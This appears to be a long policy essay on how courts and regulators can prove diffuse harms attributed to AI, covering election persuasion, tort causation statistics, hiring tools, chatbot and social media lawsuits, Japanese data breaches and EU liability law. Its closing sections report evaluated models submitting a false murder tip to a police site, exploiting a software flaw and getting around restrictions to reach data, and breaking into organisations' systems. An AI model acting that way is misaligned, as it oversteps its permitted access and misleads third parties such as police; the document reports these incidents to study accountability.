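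The two largest effects in the table come from conversations, but Romanians were mostly watching videos. Allcott and colleagues' comparison of advertising studies suggests that little is known about how many votes videos move. Their own estimate for Facebook in 2020 is about 0.35 net votes per thousand ad impressions. At that rate, moving 350,000 votes would take a billion impressions. A study of Mexican municipal elections estimated 23 votes per thousand, which would require only about 15 million. The Mexican estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero, and it comes from local elections, where voters know less about the candidates.

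### What the effect sizes mean for each threshold

The experiments confirm that campaign influence will hardly ever meet the outcome test. Researchers who had Meta's cooperation and randomised tens of thousands of people could not establish a one-point effect, and a court without that cooperation or a randomised experiment will not do better. Evidence that few people saw the material can still defeat a claim under this test, as TikTok's viewing records might have done in Romania.

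Under the doubt test, the answer depends on how large an effect per person the judge finds plausible. If the campaign changed two votes per hundred people reached, there is no reasonable doubt about who would have made the Romanian run-off. If it changed ten per hundred and reached 3.5 million people, there is. Others can check a judge's reasoning if the judge states the assumed effect and reach. Austria's judges said only that influence "could not be excluded", which assumes an effect without stating it.

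The breach test does not require measuring how many votes moved, and covert persuasion by a chatbot leaves evidence. Velez and colleagues point out that the slant has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so auditors could regularly ask it the same questions and notice when the answers change. Small effects still matter for the penalty, because they make a fine easier to justify than annulling the election, unless the race was very close.

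A precautionary threshold is easy to meet, since controlled experiments have shown that AI conversations can shift political opinions. That justifies modest steps such as audits, disclosure, or teaching people how chatbots persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that such teaching gives some protection. A ban on persuasive chatbots would also sacrifice benefits. Nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, more than the open conversation moved views on basic income.

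Under an error-cost threshold, a smaller effect counts as a lower probability that a campaign will decide a race. Suppose margins in two-candidate races are spread evenly between 0 and 20 points, and a campaign switches 0.2% of all voters to its candidate, who is as likely to be ahead as behind. The margin moves by 0.4 points, which changes the winner in 1% of races. At the invented costs used earlier, that probability just about justifies a duty to report, but no step further up the ladder.

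After a very close vote, even a small persuasion effect could have changed the winner. If the candidate a campaign favoured won by 0.3 points, and the campaign switched 0.2% of voters to that candidate, it decided the race. The probability that the campaign changed the winner is then the probability that it had an effect of about that size, and no court could measure an effect that small. A close result justifies more investigation, but it cannot by itself provide the 90% certainty that the earlier example required for annulment.

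### Harm from the alarm itself

Eady and colleagues note that foreign campaigns may also succeed through "second-order effects", by provoking a reaction in the target country. On this argument, a government that exaggerates AI manipulation helps the manipulator, because voters who think machines decide elections have less reason to accept a result or to vote at all. The public is receptive to such claims. In the American survey behind *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), people worried more about fake images and audio manipulating an election than about any of seven other effects of AI, and almost 40% were "extremely concerned".

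That survey measured worry, though, not whether worry reduces trust in elections. The 2020 experiments found that political advertising and the platforms themselves had no detectable effect on belief in the election's legitimacy, but they did not test warnings. Researchers could test them by showing random groups different official statements about the same campaign. Because people can rate their trust on a scale, such a test would need far fewer participants than one that counts votes.

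An official who wanted to hide a real campaign could also use this argument, by claiming to protect public confidence. The argument is more convincing as advice on how to warn the public. A warning that a foreign power is using AI to steal an election leaves voters to guess the scale. If officials instead publish how many people saw the campaign, and how many it would have had to reach to change the result, voters can judge how worried to be.

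## Whether proof about a population can replace proof about a person

An experiment can show that a chatbot changed the minds of about four people in a hundred, but not which four, because some participants would have changed their minds anyway. Studies of illness in groups of people have the same limit. So a court that awards money to one person must decide what a group figure proves about her, and American judges often convert it into a probability.

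### The probability of causation

Let RR be the relative risk. For every case in an unexposed group, an exposed group of the same size has RR cases. One of these would have happened anyway, and the other RR − 1 are extra. If nothing else distinguishes the patients, the probability that the exposure caused any one case is

(RR − 1) / RR

For the smokers in Doll and Hill's research, whose relative risk was about 10, this gives 90%. A relative risk of 2 gives exactly 50%, so a claimant who has only group statistics must show that the exposure more than doubled the risk to prove that it more likely than not caused the harm. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning in 1995 to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and the Texas Supreme Court followed in 1997.

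In the invented chatbot example, the relative risk is 1.1, so the probability that the chatbot caused any one patient's illness is 9%. All 1,100 patients lose their cases, although the chatbot made 100 of them ill. Judge Jack Weinstein used the same figures in a hypothetical about cancer in 1984, when he approved a settlement between chemical companies and Vietnam veterans exposed to the herbicide Agent Orange. He saw that under the ordinary rule a manufacturer could cause 100 cancers and owe nothing.

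Under the rule, the company's liability also jumps from no cases to all of them once the number of cases more than doubles. If the chatbot raised the number from 1,000 to 1,900, it would have caused 900 illnesses and the company would pay for none. If it raised the number to 2,100, it would have caused 1,100 and the company would pay for all 2,100.

Evidence about an individual can move the probability that an exposure caused their illness away from the average. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), New Jersey's supreme court considered a man with colon cancer who had worked with asbestos, which raised the risk of that cancer by about 55%. The formula gives a 35% probability that asbestos caused his cancer, but his expert had also ruled out other known causes, and the court treated a doubled risk as one piece of evidence and not as a requirement. If those other causes account for half of ordinary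 cases, and asbestos adds the same amount to everyone's risk, the probability for a man without them is 0.55 / (0.5 + 0.55), or 52%. A chatbot user with a relative risk of 1.1 would have to rule out the causes of more than nine tenths of ordinary cases to pass 50%, which doctors can seldom do for mental illness.

Dividing users by exposure may help more. If all 100 extra cases were among the 500,000 heaviest users, that group would have 150 cases instead of the expected 50. The relative risk would be 3, and the probability that the chatbot caused any given case would be 67%, so all 150 would win, including the 100 whom the chatbot harmed.

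The formula can also understate the harm, because the 100 extra cases are a net figure. If the chatbot made 300 people ill and kept 200 others well, it caused 27% of the cases, not 9%.

### Compensation without proof in the single case

Courts and legislatures have relaxed the rule in several ways, each for a particular gap in the evidence.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell could not find out which company had made the DES her mother took. Doctors had prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage, and it later caused cancers and abnormal growths in some of the daughters of women who took it. About 200 companies had sold it. California's supreme court held, by four votes to three, that if Sindell sued companies with a substantial share of the market, each would owe a share of her damages equal to its share of sales unless it proved that it could not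 have made the pills. This market-share liability would not help the chatbot patients, who know which chatbot they used but not whether it made them ill. It would better fit victims of AI-written fraud who cannot tell which model the fraudster used, although language models, unlike DES pills, are not interchangeable, since some are easier to misuse than others.

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the workers had mesothelioma, a cancer nearly always caused by asbestos, and had breathed asbestos at several workplaces. Scientists could not determine which employer's dust was responsible. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that each employer was liable if it had materially increased the risk.

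Britain's Supreme Court went much further in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). Enid Costello had breathed a little asbestos at a factory and some more from the air of her town, as everyone there did. The factory had raised her risk by 18%, so the probability that it had caused her illness was about 15%, but her family recovered full damages. If a court treated the chatbot example the same way, the company would pay for 1,100 illnesses even though it caused only 100. British judges have mostly confined the rule to mesothelioma, presumably to avoid such results.

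Weinstein suggested awarding damages in proportion to probability. If each illness is worth $1 million, each of the 1,100 patients would receive about $91,000. The company would pay $100 million, which equals the harm it did and so gives it the right incentive. Massachusetts's highest court used a similar calculation in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), after a doctor failed to diagnose a stomach cancer that the patient had a 37.5% chance of surviving. The family received 37.5% of $875,000. But proportional damages compensate people badly. In the chatbot case, about $91 million of the $100 million would go to people the company had not harmed, while its 100 real victims would get less than a tenth of their losses.

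A state can avoid the problem by suing for its own losses. Mississippi did so in 1994, when it sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. British Columbia passed a law allowing such suits, and Canada's Supreme Court upheld it in *British Columbia v. Imperial Tobacco* (2005). The province can claim the cost of treating a whole population without naming a patient or proving what made anyone ill. It must prove that a company broke a duty and that smoking can cause the disease. The court then presumes that the breach led people to smoke and fall ill, and the company can reduce the damages by proving otherwise. In 2025 an Ontario court approved a plan under which three tobacco companies will pay C$32.5 billion, mostly to provincial governments.

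| Rule applied to the invented example | Who receives money | What the company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient proves causation by group statistics | Nobody | $0 |
| Material increase in risk | All 1,100 patients, in full | $1.1 billion |
| Damages in proportion to probability | All 1,100 patients, about $91,000 each | $100 million |
| Suit by a state for the total | The state | $100 million |

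The last two rules require a good estimate of the relative risk. If the users were less healthy to begin with and the true relative risk was 1.0, the company would pay $100 million for harm it did not cause.

### Hiring tools and the four-fifths rule

American discrimination law has accepted group statistics as evidence for half a century. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a test excluding many more Black applicants than white ones is unlawful unless it relates to the job, even if the employer meant no harm. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, once applicants prove such a disparity, the employer must show that its practice is job-related and a business necessity. Applicants can still win if they identify an equally useful practice that excludes fewer of them.

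Federal guidelines of 1978 offered a rough measure of disparity. Suppose 600 of 1,000 male applicants and 450 of 1,000 female applicants pass a screening tool. The women's pass rate is 75% of the men's, which counts as evidence of adverse impact because it is below four fifths. At the men's rate, 600 women would have passed, so 150 of the 550 rejected women lost an interview because of the disparity. The probability that any given rejected woman was among the 150 is 27%, about half of what a court would require in an injury case.

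*Teamsters v. United States* (1977) concerned deliberate discrimination by a trucking company. The Supreme Court held that once a pattern of discrimination is proven, the law presumes that each rejected applicant was a victim, and the employer must prove that it had a lawful reason for rejecting that applicant. This is harsh on an employer with poor records, but the employer can explain its own decisions better than the applicant can.

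The four-fifths rule is unreliable in small groups. If five of ten men and three of ten women pass, the ratio is 60%, but a fair process would favour men by at least that much about one time in three. The rule can also miss harm in very large groups. If 50% of a million men and 42% of a million women pass, the ratio is 84%, which satisfies the rule, although 80,000 more women would have got an interview at the men's pass rate. Courts therefore also ask whether chance could explain the gap.

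*Mobley v. Workday* is testing this law on AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that he could sue Workday itself as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she let the age claim go ahead as a collective action, because the applicants over 40 shared the question of whether the software disadvantaged them. Workday had told her that its tools rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period the claim covers.

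Neither ruling found a disparity. Mobley still has to show that the software scored older people lower, which his own rejections cannot show. In an age case, the defendant can defend itself by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Federal agencies are less likely to bring such cases because President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to give disparate-impact claims low priority, but that order does not bind private plaintiffs.

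### The social media trials of 2026

Lawsuits over teenagers' mental health have used both individual and aggregate proof against Meta. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that on 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child, a day after a New Mexico jury ruled against Meta. The Los Angeles jury awarded her $6 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July.

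Before the trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who supervises the California cases, ruled in 2025 that most of the families' experts could testify that social media can cause such harm. California judges exclude speculative opinions but leave disagreements between qualified experts to the jury. Jurors then decide whether the company's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. The families don't have to prove that the conduct doubled the risk.

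Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that experts reject the premise that social media is addictive. Testimony supporting that premise can be weak. In a separate Tennessee case against Meta, a psychologist told jurors that social media was a challenging presence in the lives of 15% to 20% of his patients (Law360's *Social Media Use Has Addiction Hallmarks, Meta Jury Told*). His patients are not a random sample of the population, and the figure has no comparison group, so it cannot establish a relative risk.

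Rival causes are also harder to assess in one person than in a population. Before the next round of trials, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). A study of 10,000 teenagers could compare those from violent homes who used Instagram heavily with others from such homes who did not, but jurors must judge how one teenager would have fared without the app.

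The second Los Angeles trial might have shown whether other jurors agreed, but Meta settled during jury selection. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, then did the same. Lawyers choose such test cases partly for their strength, so even a run of verdicts would be weak evidence about the average teenager.

State governments suing Meta did not need to prove what had made any one teenager ill. They accused the company of hiding addictive features and collecting children's data without parental consent, and sought a penalty for each violation. Counting violations produces enormous sums with no clear link to harm. Before trial, the states proposed a penalty of $1.4 trillion and Meta proposed $4 million. The judge called the states' figure unreasonable and Meta's "not even a slap on the hand" (Law360's *Judge Decries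 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*).

The trial began in August and ended within about a week, when Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion, about 8% of its 2025 revenue. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that Meta also accepted daily time limits for children and an end to notifications during school hours. The settlement did not establish whether Instagram had made teenagers ill, but it changed the product for millions of them, which a verdict in one person's case could not have done.

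The gap between violations and harm was just as wide in a New Mexico privacy case that September. A jury found that Facebook had committed over 43 million violations, or roughly 20 for each resident. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, reports a maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, which would total $215 billion. The state later asked for $35–40 billion, while Meta argued that nobody had proved any harm and proposed between $345 million and $3.45 billion (Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*). A jury can establish a breach without measuring harm, but the judge then has little to guide the size of the penalty.

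### The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

California has combined similar claims by families and former users against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, into one proceeding in San Francisco. It had 33 cases on 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In July the plaintiffs' lawyers had expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Combining cases lets one judge decide shared questions, such as whether a chatbot counts as a product. It does not settle what caused each death, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) expects the negligence claims to depend on causation, case by case.

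Unlike the voters in an election case, these families have a written record of the exposure. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. He believes ChatGPT convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged despair or failed to direct a user to help, but not what the user would have done without the chatbot. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, OpenAI answered that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

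The number of lawsuits is not evidence of a higher suicide rate among users. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025. At the world's average rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many would have confided in it. But if the chatbot raised the risk by 10%, it would cause about 7,200 extra deaths a year, and the formula would give each family a 9% probability that it caused their relative's death. A family whose transcript shows the chatbot actively encouraging suicide has a much stronger case than the average family.

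State attorneys general have again chosen claims that don't require proof that a product harmed a particular person. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. The states describe suicides and delusions as examples of the danger, but a false claim about safety can be unlawful whether or not it led to any of them.

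### What studies of chatbot users show

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used ChatGPT longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more.

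That last finding may not reflect harm, because participants chose how long to talk and lonely people may have talked more. The conditions that the trial assigned at random, such as voice or text, had small and mixed effects. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is worse than not using one. It was also far too small to detect a rare illness, which would take millions of participants.

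Later studies are larger or better controlled, but they do not agree. Roy Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,800 American adults and found that daily users of generative AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. If a fifth of other people have such symptoms, the relative risk is about 1.2, so AI would be responsible for only about 18% of the cases among daily users even if it explained the whole difference. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomised about 3,500 people and found that a month of emotional conversations with AI did not clearly improve their well-being. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot designed for therapy to about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders, and this group's symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list.

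None of these studies provides a relative risk for suicide, which most of the families in San Francisco would need in order to rely on group statistics. The studies also differ on whether the average effect on mood is good or bad, so they would not support a claim for the total cost like British Columbia's. Researchers could get a much better estimate by linking usage records to health records, with users' consent, and following heavy users who had similar health before they started.

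### Japan's 830 breaches

Japanese companies must tell the Personal Information Protection Commission about leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, companies reported fewer than 200 cases of unauthorised access each month from April to June 2026, and 830 in the first 16 days of October.

At 200 a month, one would expect about 107 reports in 16 days. The other 723 reports, 87% of the total, are above the earlier rate, and the true share is higher because the monthly figures were below 200. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 reports for September, and measured against that month the share is still about 80%. Chance cannot explain a rise of this size. Compared with 200 a month, the relative risk is about 8, far above the doubling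 that courts ask for in injury cases.

Even so, the 87% does not tie any single breach to AI. It is the probability that a given report belongs to the increase, whatever caused it. The chatbot example compared users with other people, but this one compares October with spring, so anything else that changed in those months could also explain the increase. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers using AI tools, which are good at finding weaknesses.

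One hack may have produced many reports, because when attackers break into a company that provides software to others, each client may have to report its own leak. This has misled readers of Japanese figures before. In the year to March 2025, reports of leaks involving My Number, the national identification system, rose from 334 to 2,052. Daily Excelsior's *Personal info leak reaches record high in Japan* attributes 1,726 of them to unauthorised access to the software of one company, MKSystem. Without those, the number would have fallen slightly, to 326.

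A private survey suggests that attacks on suppliers are growing but do not account for all breaches. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports fewer than 10 such attacks a month until the summer and 52 in November, out of 237 breaches. The survey may count an attack on a supplier once, whereas the Commission receives a report from every client. An attack on the KARTE service in November affected about 2,200 companies. If all of them had reported it, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the 2,094 the Commission received between 1 April and 16 October. It happened too late to explain October's figure, but an earlier attack of the same kind could.

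Other explanations concern when companies notice and report a breach:

- Companies report a breach when they discover it, so some of October's reports may concern break-ins from earlier months.
- News of large leaks may have led companies to check their systems, or to report incidents they would previously have ignored.
- Attackers may have found a flaw in widely used software and exploited it by ordinary means.
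- Criminal groups may have turned to Japan for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an easier market for stolen data.

The Commission could test several of these with information that companies already have. It could ask each company when the break-in began and whether it came through a supplier, and then count hacks instead of reports. If 600 of the 830 reports came from a few suppliers, the remaining 230 would still be about twice the spring rate. The Commission could use a random sample of 100 reports to estimate the share that came through suppliers to within about ten percentage points. It is harder to establish whether attackers used AI, because a victim's records may show that an attack was unusually fast without showing what carried it out.

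At the end of October, Japan's Chief Cabinet Secretary, Minoru Kihara, promised a package of emergency measures without waiting for those answers. Helping companies fix weaknesses and holding suppliers to stricter security rules would reduce the damage whether the cause was AI, a single flaw or a busy criminal group. Penalizing the developer of an AI model would require evidence that attackers had used that model, which the count of 830 does not provide.

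## Who holds the evidence and who should have to produce it

A company that is hacked can seldom tell whether the attacker used AI, but the developer of the AI model may know, because it stores what people type. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The victims' records could show an intrusion, but only Anthropic's showed that Claude had carried it out. Similarly, TikTok knew which Romanians had watched the paid videos, and OpenAI knows how long each user talks to ChatGPT. In each case, the people who would have to prove the harm do not have the evidence.

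### The case for asking whoever knows

Jeremy Bentham argued two centuries ago that a court should demand proof from whichever party can supply it with the least delay, trouble and expense. American courts have a similar rule for facts that only one side knows. The rule saves effort and gives companies a reason to keep good records, because they lose when evidence is missing.

The burden of proof combines the duty to produce evidence with the risk of losing if the evidence is inconclusive, and a law can separate the two. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), parents challenged a school district's plan for their disabled son and argued that the district should have to prove the plan adequate because it had the expertise and the records. The US Supreme Court left the burden on the parents. Justice O'Connor accepted that schools have an advantage, but noted that the law already required them to open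 their files to parents and gave parents access to an independent expert. Since both sides could see the evidence, she saw less reason to change who loses when it is inconclusive.

### Trade secrets, private conversations and innocent defendants

Companies object that their evidence includes trade secrets. A claimant may have links to a competitor, and a safety filter is less effective once outsiders know how it works. Judges can limit who reads a document, black out parts of it or close part of a hearing. These measures cost money and sometimes fail, and they prevent the public from checking the result, as secret intelligence did in Romania.

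Protecting companies' secrets also makes a refusal to hand over records more informative. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a chatbot is harmful, and that 80% of companies with a harmful chatbot would refuse. If half of the companies with harmless chatbots would also refuse, to protect their secrets, a refusal raises the probability of harm only to 41%. If confidentiality measures cut that half to 10%, a refusal raises the probability to 77%.

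The privacy objection is that chat records contain the medical worries and confessions of people who have no part in the dispute. In *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company in 2025 to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A sample that size is large enough to estimate how common a fault is. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 2,000 times, give or take 45. But anonymous conversations can't show who later fell ill. That would require linking conversations to health records, which a neutral body could do without showing the company the diagnoses or the claimant other people's conversations. Privacy is therefore a good reason to restrict who sees the records, but a weaker reason to leave them unused.

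The hardest objection to answer is that a company may have to pay for harm it did not cause. In the invented example, a company that had to disprove each patient's claim would lose every case, even if it opened its files, because no file shows whether its product made a particular patient ill. The argument for asking whoever has the evidence therefore does not apply to that question. It does apply to whether users fall ill more often than similar people, whether heavy users are worse off, and whether the company skipped a test.

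A duty to hand over studies also gives a company a reason not to do them. According to court filings unsealed in November 2025, Meta's researchers found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and the company then ended the project. Meta said the method was flawed. Whether or not it was, a rule that covers only existing documents favors companies that don't study harm, so a law also has to require some measurement of it.

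### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985, applies part of this reasoning. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful, so a claimant must prove only the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, and the preamble names AI systems as an example. Information does not count. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, although a column in it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company may argue that a harmful answer is information too. Claimants can reply that they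 are suing over the system that produced the answer, and the preamble supports them, since it holds manufacturers responsible for products designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. A person who loses only money, privacy or a fair chance at a job gets no compensation under it. JPMorgan, for example, makes customers bear the losses their AI agents cause (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026), and the directive does not change that. The directive therefore covers illness among the diffuse harms that people blame on AI, but not most fraud, biased hiring or swayed votes.

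A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use, including by children. Once a claimant has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Courts will have to work out what "plausible" means. EU competition law has a similar rule, which the Court of Justice was still clarifying in January 2026 (Mondaq, *CJEU clarifies the standard for accessing evidence in competition damages cases*).

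The company may also have to compile its evidence in a form the claimant can understand. The law firm CMS points out that a defendant will sometimes have to help the claimant against its own interest. But the duty covers only evidence the company has, not studies it never carried out.

In five situations the court must presume part of the claimant's case, unless the company proves otherwise:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
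|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose evidence it had to disclose | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product is defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product is defective |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
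| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

A company that refuses to disclose its records concedes that its product is defective, but not that the defect made anyone ill. According to the preamble to the European Union law, the rule on mandatory safety requirements also covers products that lack legally required logging.

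A patient in the invented example could use the directive to obtain safety tests and usage figures, but these might not be enough. Ten in eleven users with the illness would have had it anyway, so the illness is hardly typical of the defect, and a 9% chance that the defect caused hers is not "likely" on any ordinary reading. Disclosure would help her far more if the company's records showed that she was one of the heaviest users. If all the extra cases are among those users, the probability for her is 67%.

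Whether 67% is enough depends on where she sues. German courts ordinarily require near certainty, so a rule that accepts a likely cause matters a great deal there. Irish courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not, so the rule may change little there.

The directive applies to products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. Chatbots released before then stay under the old rules unless the company substantially modifies them. An update counts as a substantial modification if it goes beyond what the company foresaw in its first risk assessment and increases the danger or adds a new one. Companies will probably argue that they foresaw most updates.

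### National laws days before the deadline

Each member state has to put the directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three states as finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage, and five with no known progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but on 4 December Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

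The delay matters because a directive binds governments, not companies. Until a country passes a law implementing the directive, a patient there cannot rely on it directly against a chatbot developer. Judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state.

The national versions may also differ on the "excessive difficulties" test, the part that matters most for diffuse harm. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording, although the directive does not expressly allow states to vary the test.

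### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. National fault laws can cover discrimination and financial loss, which the product rules leave out. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach influenced the system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the loss.

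The presumption would have suited a hiring tool better than a chatbot. A rejected applicant can often show that a low score cost her an interview, but not that biased training data lowered the score, and the presumption would have filled that gap. It would have helped the chatbot patient less, because she has the transcript but cannot show that the conversation made her ill.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Some governments and industry groups thought the AI Act and the new product rules were enough, and the Commission had begun a campaign to simplify EU law for business. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected to the withdrawal. A rejected applicant therefore still depends on her country's ordinary rules of evidence and on discrimination law.

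### Researchers and platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society, such as those to elections and public health, without first identifying a victim or a breach of the law. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the platform's home country, often Ireland, vets them and sends the platform the request. The platform may ask to change the request to protect its trade secrets or security, but it must propose another way to supply suitable data.

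The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. The data that researchers can request under them includes records of what individual users saw and the results of a platform's own experiments. Researchers could have used the user records to measure the reach of the Romanian campaign, and the experiments could show effects that no outside survey can detect. Vetting takes too long to help a court two days before a run-off, but the findings could inform the rules for the next election.

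Platforms must also let qualified researchers use data that is already public, and enforcement has concentrated on this duty. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International data on posts about that month's German election. X contested the order, and the election took place before the dispute was resolved. In October the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures for requesting data so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers, and X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in early 2026. Since platforms resist sharing even public data, researchers who ask for viewing histories will probably face longer disputes.

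Article 40 covers only services the Commission has designated as very large. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the 45 million threshold. A companion chatbot below the threshold would not be covered, however much its users confided in it.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, during a test in which it invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 visited a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. It submitted a form there as if it might know something about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip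 to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them, though the dates above are 81 days apart.

The police had the tip from the first day, but nothing in it could have led them to Anthropic, whose transcripts were the only record that a model had written it. One false tip did little damage, but if many companies' models sent such tips, detectives would notice that more of their leads were worthless without being able to tell which ones came from models.

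Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and got around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the impact minimal and withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. Withholding the names is a reasonable way to protect the organisations, but outsiders can then check the company's judgement only when an affected organisation speaks up, as the Philadelphia police did.

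### What logs, marks and databases can trace

Logs record what a system did, but someone has to search them well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents. The company found a fourth, from January, only after it assembled transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, and noticed that the scan had missed some of the transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Having to show records to an outsider can therefore lead a company to find incidents it had missed.

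Logs have gaps that better searching cannot fill. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer leaves no record with the developer. Logs also show what a chatbot wrote but not what its user then did. And companies may delete them too soon. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, while the Product Liability Directive allows claims for ten years, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear.

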